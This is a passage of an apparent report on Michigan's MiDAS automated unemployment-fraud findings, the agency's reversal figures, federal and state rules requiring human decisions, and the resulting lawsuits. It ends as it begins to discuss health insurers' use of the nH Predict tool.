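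Cahoo neglected the agency's messages in 2014, but that is very weak evidence that she had lied about leaving a job in January 2013. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and ignoring letters in her account, because she was no longer seeking benefits. According to Lawson's 2021 opinion, someone opened the account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and Cahoo testified that she had probably seen the documents.

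A claimant had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. The agency could accept a late appeal for good cause, but the notices left this out, and many people learned of the finding only after the deadline. MiDAS then issued a letter demanding repayment, the penalty and interest. If the claimant did not pay, MiDAS sent requests to the federal and state tax authorities to intercept her refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency garnished her wages, taking part of her pay before she received it.

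Kristen Mendyk lost $5,983.71 in this way between May 2014 and July 2016. The agency had mailed its questionnaires and findings to an address she said she had left, and several of its later letters came back undelivered. She conceded that she was responsible for keeping her address current and that she had misreported her wages, but said the misreporting was a mistake. She may not have answered the questionnaires because they went to the wrong address, a possibility the logic tree did not take into account.

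### What the staff did

Employees could carry out any stage of a case except generating the questionnaire. The agency's records marked each move from one stage to the next with either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant MiDAS. In Mendyk's file, an employee had opened the cases, but MiDAS then moved them from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness who reviewed the file nevertheless concluded that an examiner had made the findings. Another witness reached the same conclusion about Cahoo without seeing the screen that recorded the stages. The agency's own witnesses could not reliably tell whether a person had decided a case, so an outsider had little chance of doing so.

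Cahoo and others sued FAST and a consulting firm that had worked on the project. The companies argued that human examiners had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. Lawson thought this missed the point, because employees applied the same logic trees as MiDAS and also found fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered.

Michelle Davison's case shows the consequences. Employees' names appear beside every entry but one in the relevant part of her file. In October 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and a later notice sent there was returned as undeliverable. She phoned with a new address on 29 December. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and on 15 January 2015 it found that she had committed fraud. An employee free to consider the returned notice would have had an obvious alternative explanation for her silence. Davison appealed late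 and won in May 2017.

Unlike the Arkansas nurse, a Michigan employee had formal authority to make the decision, but the rules had already determined the outcome. The employee's decision was therefore no more a human review than the nurse's visit was. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had repeatedly recommended against the fraud logic trees because a fraud finding required substantial evidence, and that the agency had not followed his advice.

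Hyon Pak's case involved more human judgment. He had answered an older questionnaire by hand in 2012, so an employee had to enter his answers into MiDAS. Another employee, Pamela Sagady, swore that she had decided the case on the information available to her, including an earlier fraud finding against him. Lawson accepted that people had been involved and had evidence to work from. The agency later allowed Pak another appeal and reversed these findings too. This is only one case, but it shows that an agency may reverse a finding even when a reviewer has exercised real judgment.

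### A proposal for examiner review

CSG Government Solutions, the consulting firm that Cahoo and others sued alongside FAST, advised the agency on detecting fraud and later managed the MiDAS project. It had suggested a different design, in which MiDAS would recommend a decision in every case and an examiner would review it. If the examiner agreed, she would need to do nothing more. If she wanted to reach a decision "contrary to the decision recommended by the system", the case would go on hold until a manager approved the change.

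Agreeing with MiDAS would finish the examiner's work, whereas disagreeing would delay the case and could lead a manager to question her judgment. An examiner with a long queue and a mild doubt has good reason to accept the recommendation. Her feedback is also lopsided, because her manager sees every case in which she departs from the system and none in which she wrongly follows it.

Suppose MiDAS recommends fraud findings in 100 cases and 40 of them are wrong. The examiner spots 20 of the mistakes. Her manager reviews only those 20 corrections and rejects five of them, so 15 people are cleared and 25 are wrongly found to have committed fraud. Those 25 include the 20 people whose cases the manager never reviewed because the examiner had missed the mistake.

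There is a reasonable case for some check of this kind, because examiners can be careless or inconsistent, and a manager who sees many of them overriding the same rule might realise that the rule is bad. The requirement would also have applied to an examiner who wanted to find fraud where MiDAS had not. But the agency could have had these benefits without discouraging disagreement, by having managers also check a random sample of cases where examiners agreed with MiDAS, or by requiring their approval for every fraud finding, whatever MiDAS recommended.

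Some of CSG's other advice would have pushed examiners further towards finding fraud. It urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought the result too punitive. It also suggested removing some of the questionnaire answers that led to findings of no fraud, such as those about whether the overpayment resulted from a mistake. Examiners would then have had less evidence of innocence. But CSG also recommended that the questionnaire state plainly that it concerned fraud and give the amount at stake, which the agency did not do.

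Michigan never tested the proposal. Its request for bids, which CSG helped to write, called for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", as Lawson quotes it. Evidence on how far reviewers would have deferred to MiDAS under CSG's design therefore has to come from experiments on other systems.

### The agency's re-examination of its findings

In August 2015, Sharon Moffet-Massey, director of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, had the agency stop using MiDAS to decide fraud cases automatically. She testified that employees had told her the system was treating problems such as late filing as fraud, when they normally raised only a question of overpayment. The agency then began re-examining its fraud findings and published the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

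The results cover 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed. MiDAS had originally resolved 40,195 of these, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. In the other 22,589, MiDAS had started the case and then referred it to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44%. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, the same percentage that WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported.

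The figures don't show that sending a case to an investigator halved the rate of wrongful findings, because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random and the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose the agency would reverse 90% of findings against people who never answered the questionnaire and 40% of all other findings, whether or not an investigator handled the case. If 90% of the computer-decided cases and 8% of the investigated cases involved no answer, the reversal rates would be 85% and 44%, even though the investigators made no difference.

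The comparison could also understate how well investigators recognised innocent claimants, because the review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty and so omits anyone an investigator cleared at the time. It also omits 4,955 cases that had been resolved through appeals.

It is safer to conclude only that an investigator's involvement, as Michigan practised it in those years, left many fraud findings that the agency could not later defend. It reversed nearly 10,000 findings in cases that had gone to an investigator.

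By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with "some level of staff involvement" and reversed 6,872 of the fraud findings, according to its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging wages over a quarter. The agency now reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. In another 15%, it had reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, relevant information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file. An ordinary investigation would have included checking the weekly wages and speaking to the claimant.

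Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said in August that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Someone with a bill like Cahoo's could still owe the $7,095 but not the $28,380. In the May figures, only 5% of reversals were based on a finding of no overpayment. The share of people who had been paid correctly was probably higher, because when the agency had only a quarterly total, it did not know what the claimant had earned in any particular week.

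### Where the 93% figure came from

The 93% error rate that many accounts give for MiDAS comes from an earlier stage of the agency's own review. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that the agency had reviewed 22,427 cases and overturned 93% of them. The Associated Press (2017) gave the exact numbers, 20,965 findings overturned and 1,462 upheld, and reported that Michigan congressman Sander Levin had requested the inquiry.

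Others, including a federal appeals court in 2019, have credited the figure to Michigan's Auditor General. Lawson found no support for this. The plaintiffs' complaint had cited an Auditor General's report of August 2015, but their lawyer later conceded that the state had never produced one and that the figures came from news articles.

Similar numbers from other reviews may have added to the confusion. The Associated Press reported that the Auditor General found in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals over alleged misrepresentation had upheld the computer's fraud finding. But 64% were dismissed and 22% went back to the agency, so the other 92% were not all findings of innocence. In 2015 the agency had also taken thousands of appealed cases back from the judges for its staff to re-examine. FOX 17 (2015) reported that staff had affirmed fraud in 582 of the first 7,328, also 8%.

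The 93% and later 85% reversal rates are compatible because they cover different sets of cases. Michigan Public's *State review* reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, so the 2016 review reached fewer than half. If all 22,427 cases in that review are among the 40,195 that the agency later classed as computer-decided, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the rest. This estimate is approximate because the agency's count of the cases under review rose from roughly 50,000 in May 2017 to 62,784 in August. For computer-decided findings that nobody appealed, 85% is the better figure, though it measures how many findings the agency reversed rather than how many were wrong.

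### The federal rule that staff must decide

Michigan law arguably required a person to decide these cases all along. The state's employment security act directed the agency to designate "representatives who shall promptly examine claims" and make a determination on the facts. Lawson thought MiDAS was clearly not a designated representative. The agency developed the system while this provision was in force.

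The US Department of Labor helps fund state unemployment programs and attaches conditions to the money. In September 2015 one of its officials warned Moffet-Massey that an automated system may not determine fraud. She had already switched off the feature, but replied that her staff had spent "countless hours" searching the federal manuals and found no such limit. On 1 October the Department sent its position to every state in program letter 01-16, *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation* (2015). In November it formally found that Michigan's practice had violated federal requirements.

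Under the letter, "determinations of fraud must be made by agency staff". The Department reasoned that the agency has to judge credibility and intent when information conflicts. That reasoning applies to MiDAS, which had no means of assessing either.

The letter also requires an investigation before the decision. The agency must contact the claimant, tell her about any conflicting information and let her rebut it. Staff must independently verify a match between databases. The written decision must give the facts and reasons behind it. A later set of answers to states' questions, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation*, explains what this means in practice:

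- A second database does not count as independent verification. The agency must check with a different kind of source, such as the employer or the claimant.
- A quarterly wage total is not enough to establish an overpayment in a given week. A state may sometimes average wages within a pay period of up to a month, after trying to get weekly figures from both sides.
- If a claimant doesn't respond, the state may stop paying her until she does, but her silence alone cannot show that earlier payments were improper.
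- The state must make reasonable attempts to reach her, including by phone or email if it has those details.

These rules would have interrupted the MiDAS process at several points. The state could not have found that the man with $6,500 in quarterly wages was overpaid based on that figure alone, or decided Davison's case because she did not reply. The Department does let a state issue an overpayment decision without further staff action if the claimant has had proper notice and does not reply, and the employer has supplied enough information. It never allows a state to issue a fraud decision this way.

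Federal law protects claimants mainly before the decision. Unless state law forbids it, a state may start collecting as soon as it issues the decision, even while an appeal is pending. If staff investigate poorly, the claimant may still lose money before a judge hears her case.

### Public Act 522 and current law

Michigan then passed a law requiring a person to decide whether there was fraud. The Michigan Legislature's *2016 PA 0522* (2016), which took effect on 9 April 2017, provides that a fraud determination "shall not be based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy" in information from the claimant or employer. An agency employee or agent "must examine the facts and independently determine" that the person is responsible for "a willful or intentional violation" before the agency makes its determination.

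The rule against relying "solely" on a discrepancy would have been easy to satisfy by itself, because the agency could have argued that a wage mismatch plus an unanswered questionnaire was more than a discrepancy. The duty to examine the facts and decide independently is much harder to meet. On a natural reading, it requires an employee to look at the evidence behind the fraud flag and reach her own conclusion about intent, not just confirm that there was an overpayment or run the file through the old logic tree by hand.

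The Act sets no minimum time for the examination, and these provisions do not themselves require the employee to speak to the claimant or record the reasons for her decision. They also don't rule out a procedure like CSG's, in which an examiner needs permission to disagree, although it would be hard to call her decision independent if a manager regularly refused it.

The Act's rules about evidence may protect claimants more reliably than its rule about reviewers. For benefit years beginning on or after 1 May 2017, the agency needs weekly wage information from the employer to establish fraud based on unreported earnings. The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016), the bill that became the Act, also bars the agency from using averaged quarterly wages to reduce benefits. Averaging accounted for most of the reversals in the May 2017 figures. A ban on it works even when the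 examiner is tired or inclined to trust the computer.

Public Act 522 kept the penalties of two and four times the overpayment, but the legislature revised them later in 2017. According to the summary *2017 House Bill 5166 / Public Act 226* (2017), the bill as introduced allowed a penalty for identity theft of up to four times the benefits obtained, and a much smaller one for a second offence that did not involve identity theft.

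The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) stated that trained staff had investigated and decided every fraud case since August 2015, and that they contacted the claimant, the employer or both if they needed more information. Federal guidance is stricter, because it requires the agency to contact the claimant in every case, even if it has already contacted the employer. The agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) announced a federal grant of $2,609,000 to hire 30 temporary staff for fraud investigations through June 2024. Neither statement gives the number of cases each investigator handles or how often investigators reject a fraud flag. Those figures would be better evidence of independent examination than the size of the staff.

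The current version of the *Michigan Employment Security Act*, in effect since 17 July 2026, keeps the requirement for a human decision in nearly the same words. It also requires the agency to consider certain waivers on its own initiative before it starts to recover an overpayment. One covers a claimant who unintentionally gave the wrong wages when her employer had supplied no figures or inaccurate ones, and another covers the agency's own clerical errors. A claimant who made an intentional false statement cannot have the debt waived. The agency employee's judgment about intent can therefore determine whether someone owes a penalty on top of the overpayment or has nothing to repay.

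## Michigan: what the courts decided about the fraud findings

Claimants brought three main lawsuits over the fraud findings. *Zynda v. Arwood* sought to change how the agency would treat people in future, *Cahoo* sought damages from officials and software companies, and *Bauserman* sought damages from the state itself. All three ended at least partly in settlements. The rulings mostly concern what the agency had to tell claimants before taking their money, and who must pay if it failed to. No court in these cases held that a person must decide whether a claimant committed fraud. Michigan's rule requiring this comes from Public Act 522 and the conditions on federal funding.

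### Zynda v. Arwood: new procedures but no refunds

In April 2015, while MiDAS was still deciding cases, seven claimants sued two state officials. The United Auto Workers union (UAW) and the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal aid organisation, joined them. The agency had accused one of the claimants, Jennifer Zynda, of fraud because she and her employer gave different accounts of how her job ended. She appealed to an administrative law judge and won, but in March 2015 the agency sent her another fraud questionnaire.

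Claimants in her position had trouble finding help. A state program assisted people at unemployment hearings, but not if the agency had accused them of fraud. Many went to Sugar Law instead. Before 2013, the only lawyer there who handled unemployment cases spent less than a quarter of his time on questions about benefits, but afterwards he spent most of his time on fraud charges.

In March 2016, Judge Robert Cleland of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan mostly refused the officials' request to dismiss *Zynda et al v. Zimmer et al*. The officials had not challenged the due process claim in their motion, so it went forward without Cleland deciding it. Judge Lawson of the same court later wrote in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst. Inc* (2018) that the court had "found flaws" in MiDAS in *Zynda*. That overstates the 2016 ruling, because Cleland assumed that the plaintiffs' account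 was true and made no findings about how MiDAS worked.

He did decide that the states' sovereign immunity under the Eleventh Amendment barred a federal court from ordering Michigan to return wages and tax refunds it had already taken. The court could still order officials to follow lawful procedures from then on, even if that cost the state a great deal. If the agency wrongly took $2,000 from a woman and also cut off benefits she still qualified for, the court could order it to restore her eligibility for the coming weeks but not to return the $2,000.

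Cleland also allowed a claim about self-incrimination to proceed. The agency sent the questionnaire only to people it suspected, and asked them whether they had "intentionally" given false information to obtain benefits. A guilty claimant who answered honestly would admit every element of a crime, one who lied would commit perjury, and one who didn't answer would lose the benefits. Having an employee read the answers would not remove this problem.

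Cleland rejected the plaintiffs' claim that a penalty of four times the overpayment was an unconstitutionally excessive fine. He pointed to a case in which a court had approved a $35,000 penalty, about 21 times the loss, against a landlord who had cheated a housing authority of $1,630. His ruling left the penalty in place for people who had committed fraud, so claimants needed a reliable way to contest the accusation.

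The parties settled in February 2017. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) and the Detroit Free Press' *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* (2017), the agency would:

- stop collecting from people who had received fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015, while its staff reviewed about 50,000 cases
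- send fraud decisions by post as well as email
- obtain employers' wage records in a form that it could match to particular weeks
- hold off collecting while a claimant's appeal was pending
- report to the plaintiffs for two years on the review and on new fraud findings

The promise to wait for appeals gives claimants more protection than the federal rules do. In *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (Hector, 2017), David Blanchard, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, emphasised the agreement's provisions for notice and time to respond. The World Socialist Web Site (2017), a partisan outlet that thought the deal too lenient, reported that the state admitted no wrongdoing and accepted no liability beyond repaying what it had unfairly collected.

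The settlement probably came closer than any ruling to guaranteeing human review. The agency said that the settlement "codifies practices" dating from August 2015, which included staff review of every potential fraud case. But the plaintiffs obtained this by bargaining, and the court did not hold that the Constitution required it, so the settlement does not help people accused by another state's software. Claimants also need somebody to enforce such an agreement. *UAW Drops Claim Over Frozen Unemployment Benefits* (Ferguson, 2025) reported that the union had accused the agency of violating an agreement to investigate potentially fraudulent claims better. The union dropped its claim on condition that the agency took steps to comply.

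### Cahoo: suing the officials personally

Because a federal court could not make Michigan pay for its past conduct, Patti Jo Cahoo and others sued nineteen agency employees and three contractors in March 2017. They sued under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people seek damages from anyone who uses state authority to violate their constitutional rights. The employees claimed qualified immunity.

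As in *Elder*, the Arkansas home-care case, this defence protects officials unless the right they violated was already clearly established. Earlier cases need not have had identical facts, but they must have put the matter beyond reasonable debate. For example, if an official approves a fraud form that leaves out the accusation, and the form violates due process, she owes no damages unless existing law had made that violation clear. The rule is meant to give officials fair warning before they become personally liable. However, a court may decide first that the law was unclear and end the claim without ruling on whether the form was lawful. The next official who approves a similar form can then raise the same defence.

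The employees lost their first appeal on the due process claim, which the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, allowed to proceed in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS ended their benefits and seized their tax refunds without any meaningful process beforehand. *Goldberg* and similar cases had long required a hearing before the government took such property, and the court held that this requirement still applied even though the use of a computer was new. The court dismissed an equal protection claim because the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone intentionally singled them out. It also dismissed a Fourth Amendment claim because the law on that point was not clearly established.

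This ruling holds officials to an old rule about the claimant's opportunity to respond, even when software breaks it. It is perhaps the ruling that people most easily mistake for a right to human review, but a caseworker who stopped payments without a hearing would violate the rule just as MiDAS allegedly did. The court was ruling on allegations, and it warned Cahoo that she would need evidence to support them later.

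In December 2020 Lawson refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone whom MiDAS had accused, partly because the claims depended on whether each person had received notice. In March 2021, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), he dismissed Hyon Pak's claims because Pak had not suffered a constitutional injury. He also dismissed the claims against three officials who had not been responsible for the agency's policies or forms. That left four plaintiffs, two contractors, and two officials: Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's former director, and Stephen Geskey, who had run its policy unit.

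Lawson concluded that the questionnaire "woefully falls short" of describing the alleged misconduct. He thought the later notices adequately explained the alleged overpayment but "came too late" because the agency had already decided the case and demanded the money. He did not rule that anyone was liable, and left a jury to decide how the defective notices had affected the plaintiffs. That question could have been a serious difficulty for Cahoo, who admitted ignoring messages from the agency and might have ignored a better questionnaire too.

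### The 2023 appeal and the dissent

Moffet-Massey and Geskey appealed, and this time they won. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote for a two-to-one majority in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The evidence showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost ongoing benefits because of MiDAS. The agency had accused each of them of fraud after the benefits in question had ended, and took their money or refused new benefits months or years later.

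In the meantime, state law gave them several ways to object. A claimant had 30 days to ask the agency to reconsider. She could then go to an administrative law judge, request a rehearing, appeal to a state commission, and go to court. Sutton thought this distinguished the case from *Goldberg*. He found no earlier case that clearly ruled out forms and appeals like Michigan's when the state took property so much later, so the two officials had qualified immunity.

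The majority expressly declined to decide whether the questionnaires and notices violated due process. It also did not rule on auto-adjudication. Cahoo argued that state and federal laws requiring agency representatives to examine claims had made it obvious that auto-adjudication was illegal. Sutton replied that, "true or not", the argument was irrelevant because Lawson had not held the two officials responsible for that part of the system, so their appeal concerned only the questionnaires and notices.

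Sutton wrote that it makes no sense to let a computer program make findings that require assessing a person's intent. He presented this as a criticism of Michigan's policy, not as support for a right to human review. He also wrote that the majority would have reached the same result if agency staff "drove the process at every turn".

Sutton also acknowledged that precedent gave some support to the complaint that the agency did nothing when its letters came back undelivered. But the plaintiffs could not use that complaint against Moffet-Massey or Geskey, because neither side had produced evidence connecting them to the handling of returned mail, and Section 1983 does not make supervisors liable merely because a subordinate did wrong. When software sends the letters and nobody deals with the ones that come back, a claimant like Michelle Davison may therefore have no official to hold responsible,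 even if her complaint is good.

Judge Alice Batchelder disagreed about when the taking occurred. In her view, a fraud finding deprived the claimant of property at once, because it disqualified her from benefits and made her owe restitution and a penalty. The claimant could therefore have sued that day without appealing first. Batchelder reasoned that a state that takes property through an established procedure must give notice and a hearing beforehand, and that a later appeal cannot make up for their absence. Only the questionnaire could meet that requirement, and Lawson had found it deficient.

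She described how little answering the form could help a claimant. It listed eight reasons the claimant might have believed she was entitled to benefits. If she chose "I needed the money", or answered that someone else had filed or certified the claim for her, the result was automatically a fraud finding. Four other answers led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding. MiDAS ignored any written explanation unless the claimant chose "Other".

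Batchelder also thought the appeals were much weaker in practice than on paper. Auditors found that the agency failed to answer over 90% of calls to the number on its notices. Claimants who got a hearing did not have the agency's information about their cases. The agency began sending its reasons to the judges privately, and when some judges expressed concern, it removed them from fraud appeals. The majority did not dispute that the system had many defects, but again saw no evidence linking the two officials to them.

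The majority's view of the timing has some support in the notices, which said that restitution might become due only after the 30 days had passed. But Batchelder's account seems closer to what the finding did, because the agency had nothing more to prove and a claimant who did nothing would owe the full amount. Still, the plaintiffs could defeat qualified immunity only if the law had been clear. Lawson and Batchelder thought it was, but Sutton and Judge Eric Murphy disagreed. An even split among four federal judges is at least some evidence that earlier cases had not settled the matter.

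The same decision kept another claimant, Suzette Heathcote, from joining the case. She had been accused of fraud through MiDAS because of income spreading. She asked to join a month after Lawson refused to certify a class, hoping to represent one herself. Her lawyer admitted that he had been content to let others pursue the matter, and the court agreed with Lawson that after nearly four years it was too late.

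### The companies that worked on MiDAS

In 2018 Lawson wrote that the contractors had played some role in putting a defective system into operation and had acted under colour of state law, meaning with the state's authority. Section 1983 could therefore apply to them even though they were private companies. By 2021 SAS was no longer a defendant, which left FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions.

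Both companies denied causing the harm. In December 2020, Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected their argument that the plaintiffs' injuries could not be traced to them. Three months later he found enough evidence of causation for a jury to consider. A jury might have treated the two companies differently, since FAST had coded the system and CSG had advised on it.

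The case settled before a jury heard it. Muyskens (2024), in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*, reported in January 2024 that the plaintiffs had dropped it that week. InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* put the payment at $180,000, or $45,000 for each of the four plaintiffs if they split it equally and paid no legal fees. Lawyers for each company said their client would clearly have won at trial. Defendants who settle often say this, and the plaintiffs' willingness to accept a fairly small sum is only weak evidence that the companies would have won. The case did not decide whether a company must pay damages for building a system that carries out a state's unlawful rules.

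### Bauserman: when the right to sue begins

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had been ineligible, had misled it, and owed $19,910. He had in fact been eligible and had concealed nothing, and he protested on time through the agency's website. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency intercepted his tax refund. He sued in September. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void" and returned his money.

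Bauserman's experience is a reason for caution about the appeals the Sixth Circuit later described. He objected within the deadline, but the agency still took his refund more than three months before it withdrew the accusation. The *Zynda* promise to delay collection during appeals would have prevented this if it had existed then.

Bauserman sued the agency in Michigan's Court of Claims on behalf of himself and others in his position, alleging that it had violated the state constitution's guarantee of due process. He had six months to bring the claim, and the agency argued that this period began with its December 2014 decision. The deadline would then have been in early June 2015, shortly before the agency took anything from him. The Court of Appeals agreed with the agency and ruled against him in 2017.

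The Michigan Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2019. It held that the harm in such a case occurs when the state first takes the person's property, so Bauserman's six months began in June 2015. Under the same rule, another claimant, Teddy Broe, had also filed in time, but a third, Karl Williams, had not.

A similar view of timing therefore helped Bauserman but hurt Cahoo. If the taking occurs when the state seizes the money, a claimant has longer to sue, but any notice that arrives before the seizure counts as advance notice. Batchelder's view would have required the agency to give proper notice before the finding, but she accepted that the time limit would also start when the claimant received it. That would be hard on people who did not realise what the letter meant until the state took their refund.

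### Damages for violating the state constitution

The agency next argued that Bauserman could not claim damages at all. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote for the majority that people can recover damages from the state when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, with two exceptions. The first is when the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, as it does for equal protection, which it directs the legislature to implement. The second is when another branch has already provided an adequate remedy, one that protects the right at least as well as a lawsuit would.

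Neither exception covered Bauserman. The agency pointed to the ordinary unemployment appeal, but Cavanagh noted that administrative bodies cannot decide constitutional questions or compensate people for losses caused by a wrongful seizure. If the state takes a $3,000 refund that a family needs for rent, and the family loses its apartment, an appeal might return the $3,000 but would not cover the cost of moving. Federal court was not an alternative because of the Eleventh Amendment.

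The ruling also made the state responsible for its employees' violations, even when the employees were not following an official policy. This avoids some of the difficulties in *Cahoo*. Qualified immunity protects individual officials, so someone who sues the state in this way should not have to overcome it. A claimant whose letters came back undelivered also would not need to show which supervisor had neglected the returned mail.

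Justice David Viviano, joined by Justice Brian Zahra, argued that the majority had violated the separation of powers. He accepted that courts can order officials to stop acting unconstitutionally. But he thought that creating a right to sue for money depends on policy judgments judges are poorly placed to make, and he found nothing in the constitution's text or history giving them this power. He also complained that the majority's test offered lawmakers little guidance, because the court would accept their remedy only if it matched what the court would have devised itself. Justice Elizabeth Clement, dissenting separately, would have kept an older test that weighed several factors, and would have denied damages under it.

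Cavanagh answered that courts routinely issue injunctions to enforce constitutional rights without any clause authorising them, and that Viviano gave no specific reason for treating money differently. Cost alone would not be a good reason because, as Cleland had noted in *Zynda*, an order about future conduct can also be expensive. Viviano's complaint about guidance is harder to dismiss. Justice Elizabeth Welch, whose vote the majority needed, wrote separately that a remedy can be adequate without making the person whole, and that successful claims of this kind would be rare. She would also have limited them to the rights in the constitution's opening Declaration of Rights. Later courts may have trouble reconciling her view of an adequate remedy with Cavanagh's stricter wording.

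The court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and held that they would support a claim "if proven", but it did not establish that MiDAS had violated anyone's rights. One allegation was that the agency had used a computerised system that did not meet due process requirements. Cavanagh listed this alongside the allegations that claimants had no proper notice and no chance to present evidence, and did not say that a claimant who had received both could still object because a computer made the finding.

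### The $20 million settlement

The legislature set aside $20 million in September 2022, two months after the ruling, and Judge Douglas Shapiro of the Court of Claims gave the settlement final approval on 29 January 2024. The State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reported that he found it fair, reasonable and adequate. His finding concerned the terms of the settlement, and the parties never had to prove or disprove that the agency had violated due process.

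To qualify for the settlement, a person needed a finding that the agency had first issued through auto-adjudication between October 2013 and August 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2023). The settlement therefore paid people who had been accused by computer without a staff decision, but only because the parties chose to define the group that way. The state also had to have first collected money from the person on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. Kristen Mendyk, one of the *Cahoo* plaintiffs, did not qualify because she had started losing money in May 2014.

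The agency originally estimated that MiDAS affected as many as 40,000 people. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reported that 8,205 were eligible for the settlement and 3,206 of them (39%) filed claims. With interest, the fund had grown to nearly $21 million, of which about $6.6 million went to the lawyers. About $8.8 million was available for economic losses, an average of about $2,700 per claimant. Another 969 awards, averaging $4,131, went to people who had suffered hardships such as eviction or bankruptcy. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the group, said everyone who qualified would receive more than the state had seized from them.

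One person, Nakeya Brown, travelled from Florida to object. She said the tax authorities had first taken her refund in April 2015, which was recent enough, but the settlement administrators had rejected her claim. An administrative law judge had found after a hearing that she was ineligible for benefits because she had voluntarily quit her job at a medical centre. Brown told Shapiro that she had not quit. He expressed sympathy but denied her objection, saying he had no authority to change the earlier decision.

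## Health insurers: claim denials made with an algorithm

The claimants in Arkansas and Michigan could rely on due process because a state had cut their care or taken their money. A patient whose private health insurer refuses to pay usually can't. She has to look for a right to human review in her insurance contract, in insurance statutes or, if she is on Medicare (the federal health program mainly for people over 65), in that program's rules.

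### Why due process rarely reaches a private insurer

Due process applies only to state action, which includes private conduct if it is so closely tied to government that courts treat it as the government's own. Chief Justice Rehnquist applied this requirement to insurers in the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999). Pennsylvania required employers or their insurers to pay for "reasonable" and "necessary" treatment of workplace injuries. An insurer that doubted a treatment met this standard could file a one-page request with a state bureau and withhold payment while independent health professionals reviewed the dispute. Injured workers sued because insurers could stop payments without first notifying them or giving them a chance to respond.

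Rehnquist held that the insurers were not state actors. Extensive regulation does not turn a private company's decision into the state's. Pennsylvania had once forbidden insurers to withhold payment during these disputes and now allowed it, but this did not amount to encouraging it. The bureau did little more than handle the form, so it wasn't responsible for what the insurer chose to do.

The workers' claims against state officials failed instead because a worker has no property interest in payment for a treatment until she has shown that it is reasonable and necessary, as Nuzzo (2000) explained in *Private Insurers Suspending Workers' Compensation Benefits Are Not State Actors*. The welfare recipients in *Goldberg* were in a stronger position because the city had already found them eligible and was paying them. A patient who asks for a new operation may therefore have a weak due process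 claim even against a government program.

The law is less clear for Medicare Advantage, in which the federal government pays private insurers to provide Medicare benefits. In 1998 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Grijalva v. Shalala* that denials by private Medicare insurers were government action. The Supreme Court vacated that decision the next year and told the lower court to reconsider it in light of *Sullivan*. The Medicare Advantage patients who later sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, did not bring a constitutional claim.

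### What nH Predict estimates

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility until 20 July, then stopped, saying that more days there were not medically necessary. By then, according to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), he had received two and a half weeks of physical therapy after a month without moving. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for him to stay until he died a year later.

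His estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth, to deny their care. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool also estimates how much function the patient may regain, how much help they will need at home and how likely they are to return to hospital.

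An estimate of this kind can be accurate for a group and wrong for many of the people in it. Suppose 100 patients with similar hip fractures stay an average of 17 days, but one of them develops an infected wound and needs 30. The forecast of 17 days was reasonable when she arrived, but it isn't evidence that she is ready to go home on day 17.

### How the tool might lead to a denial

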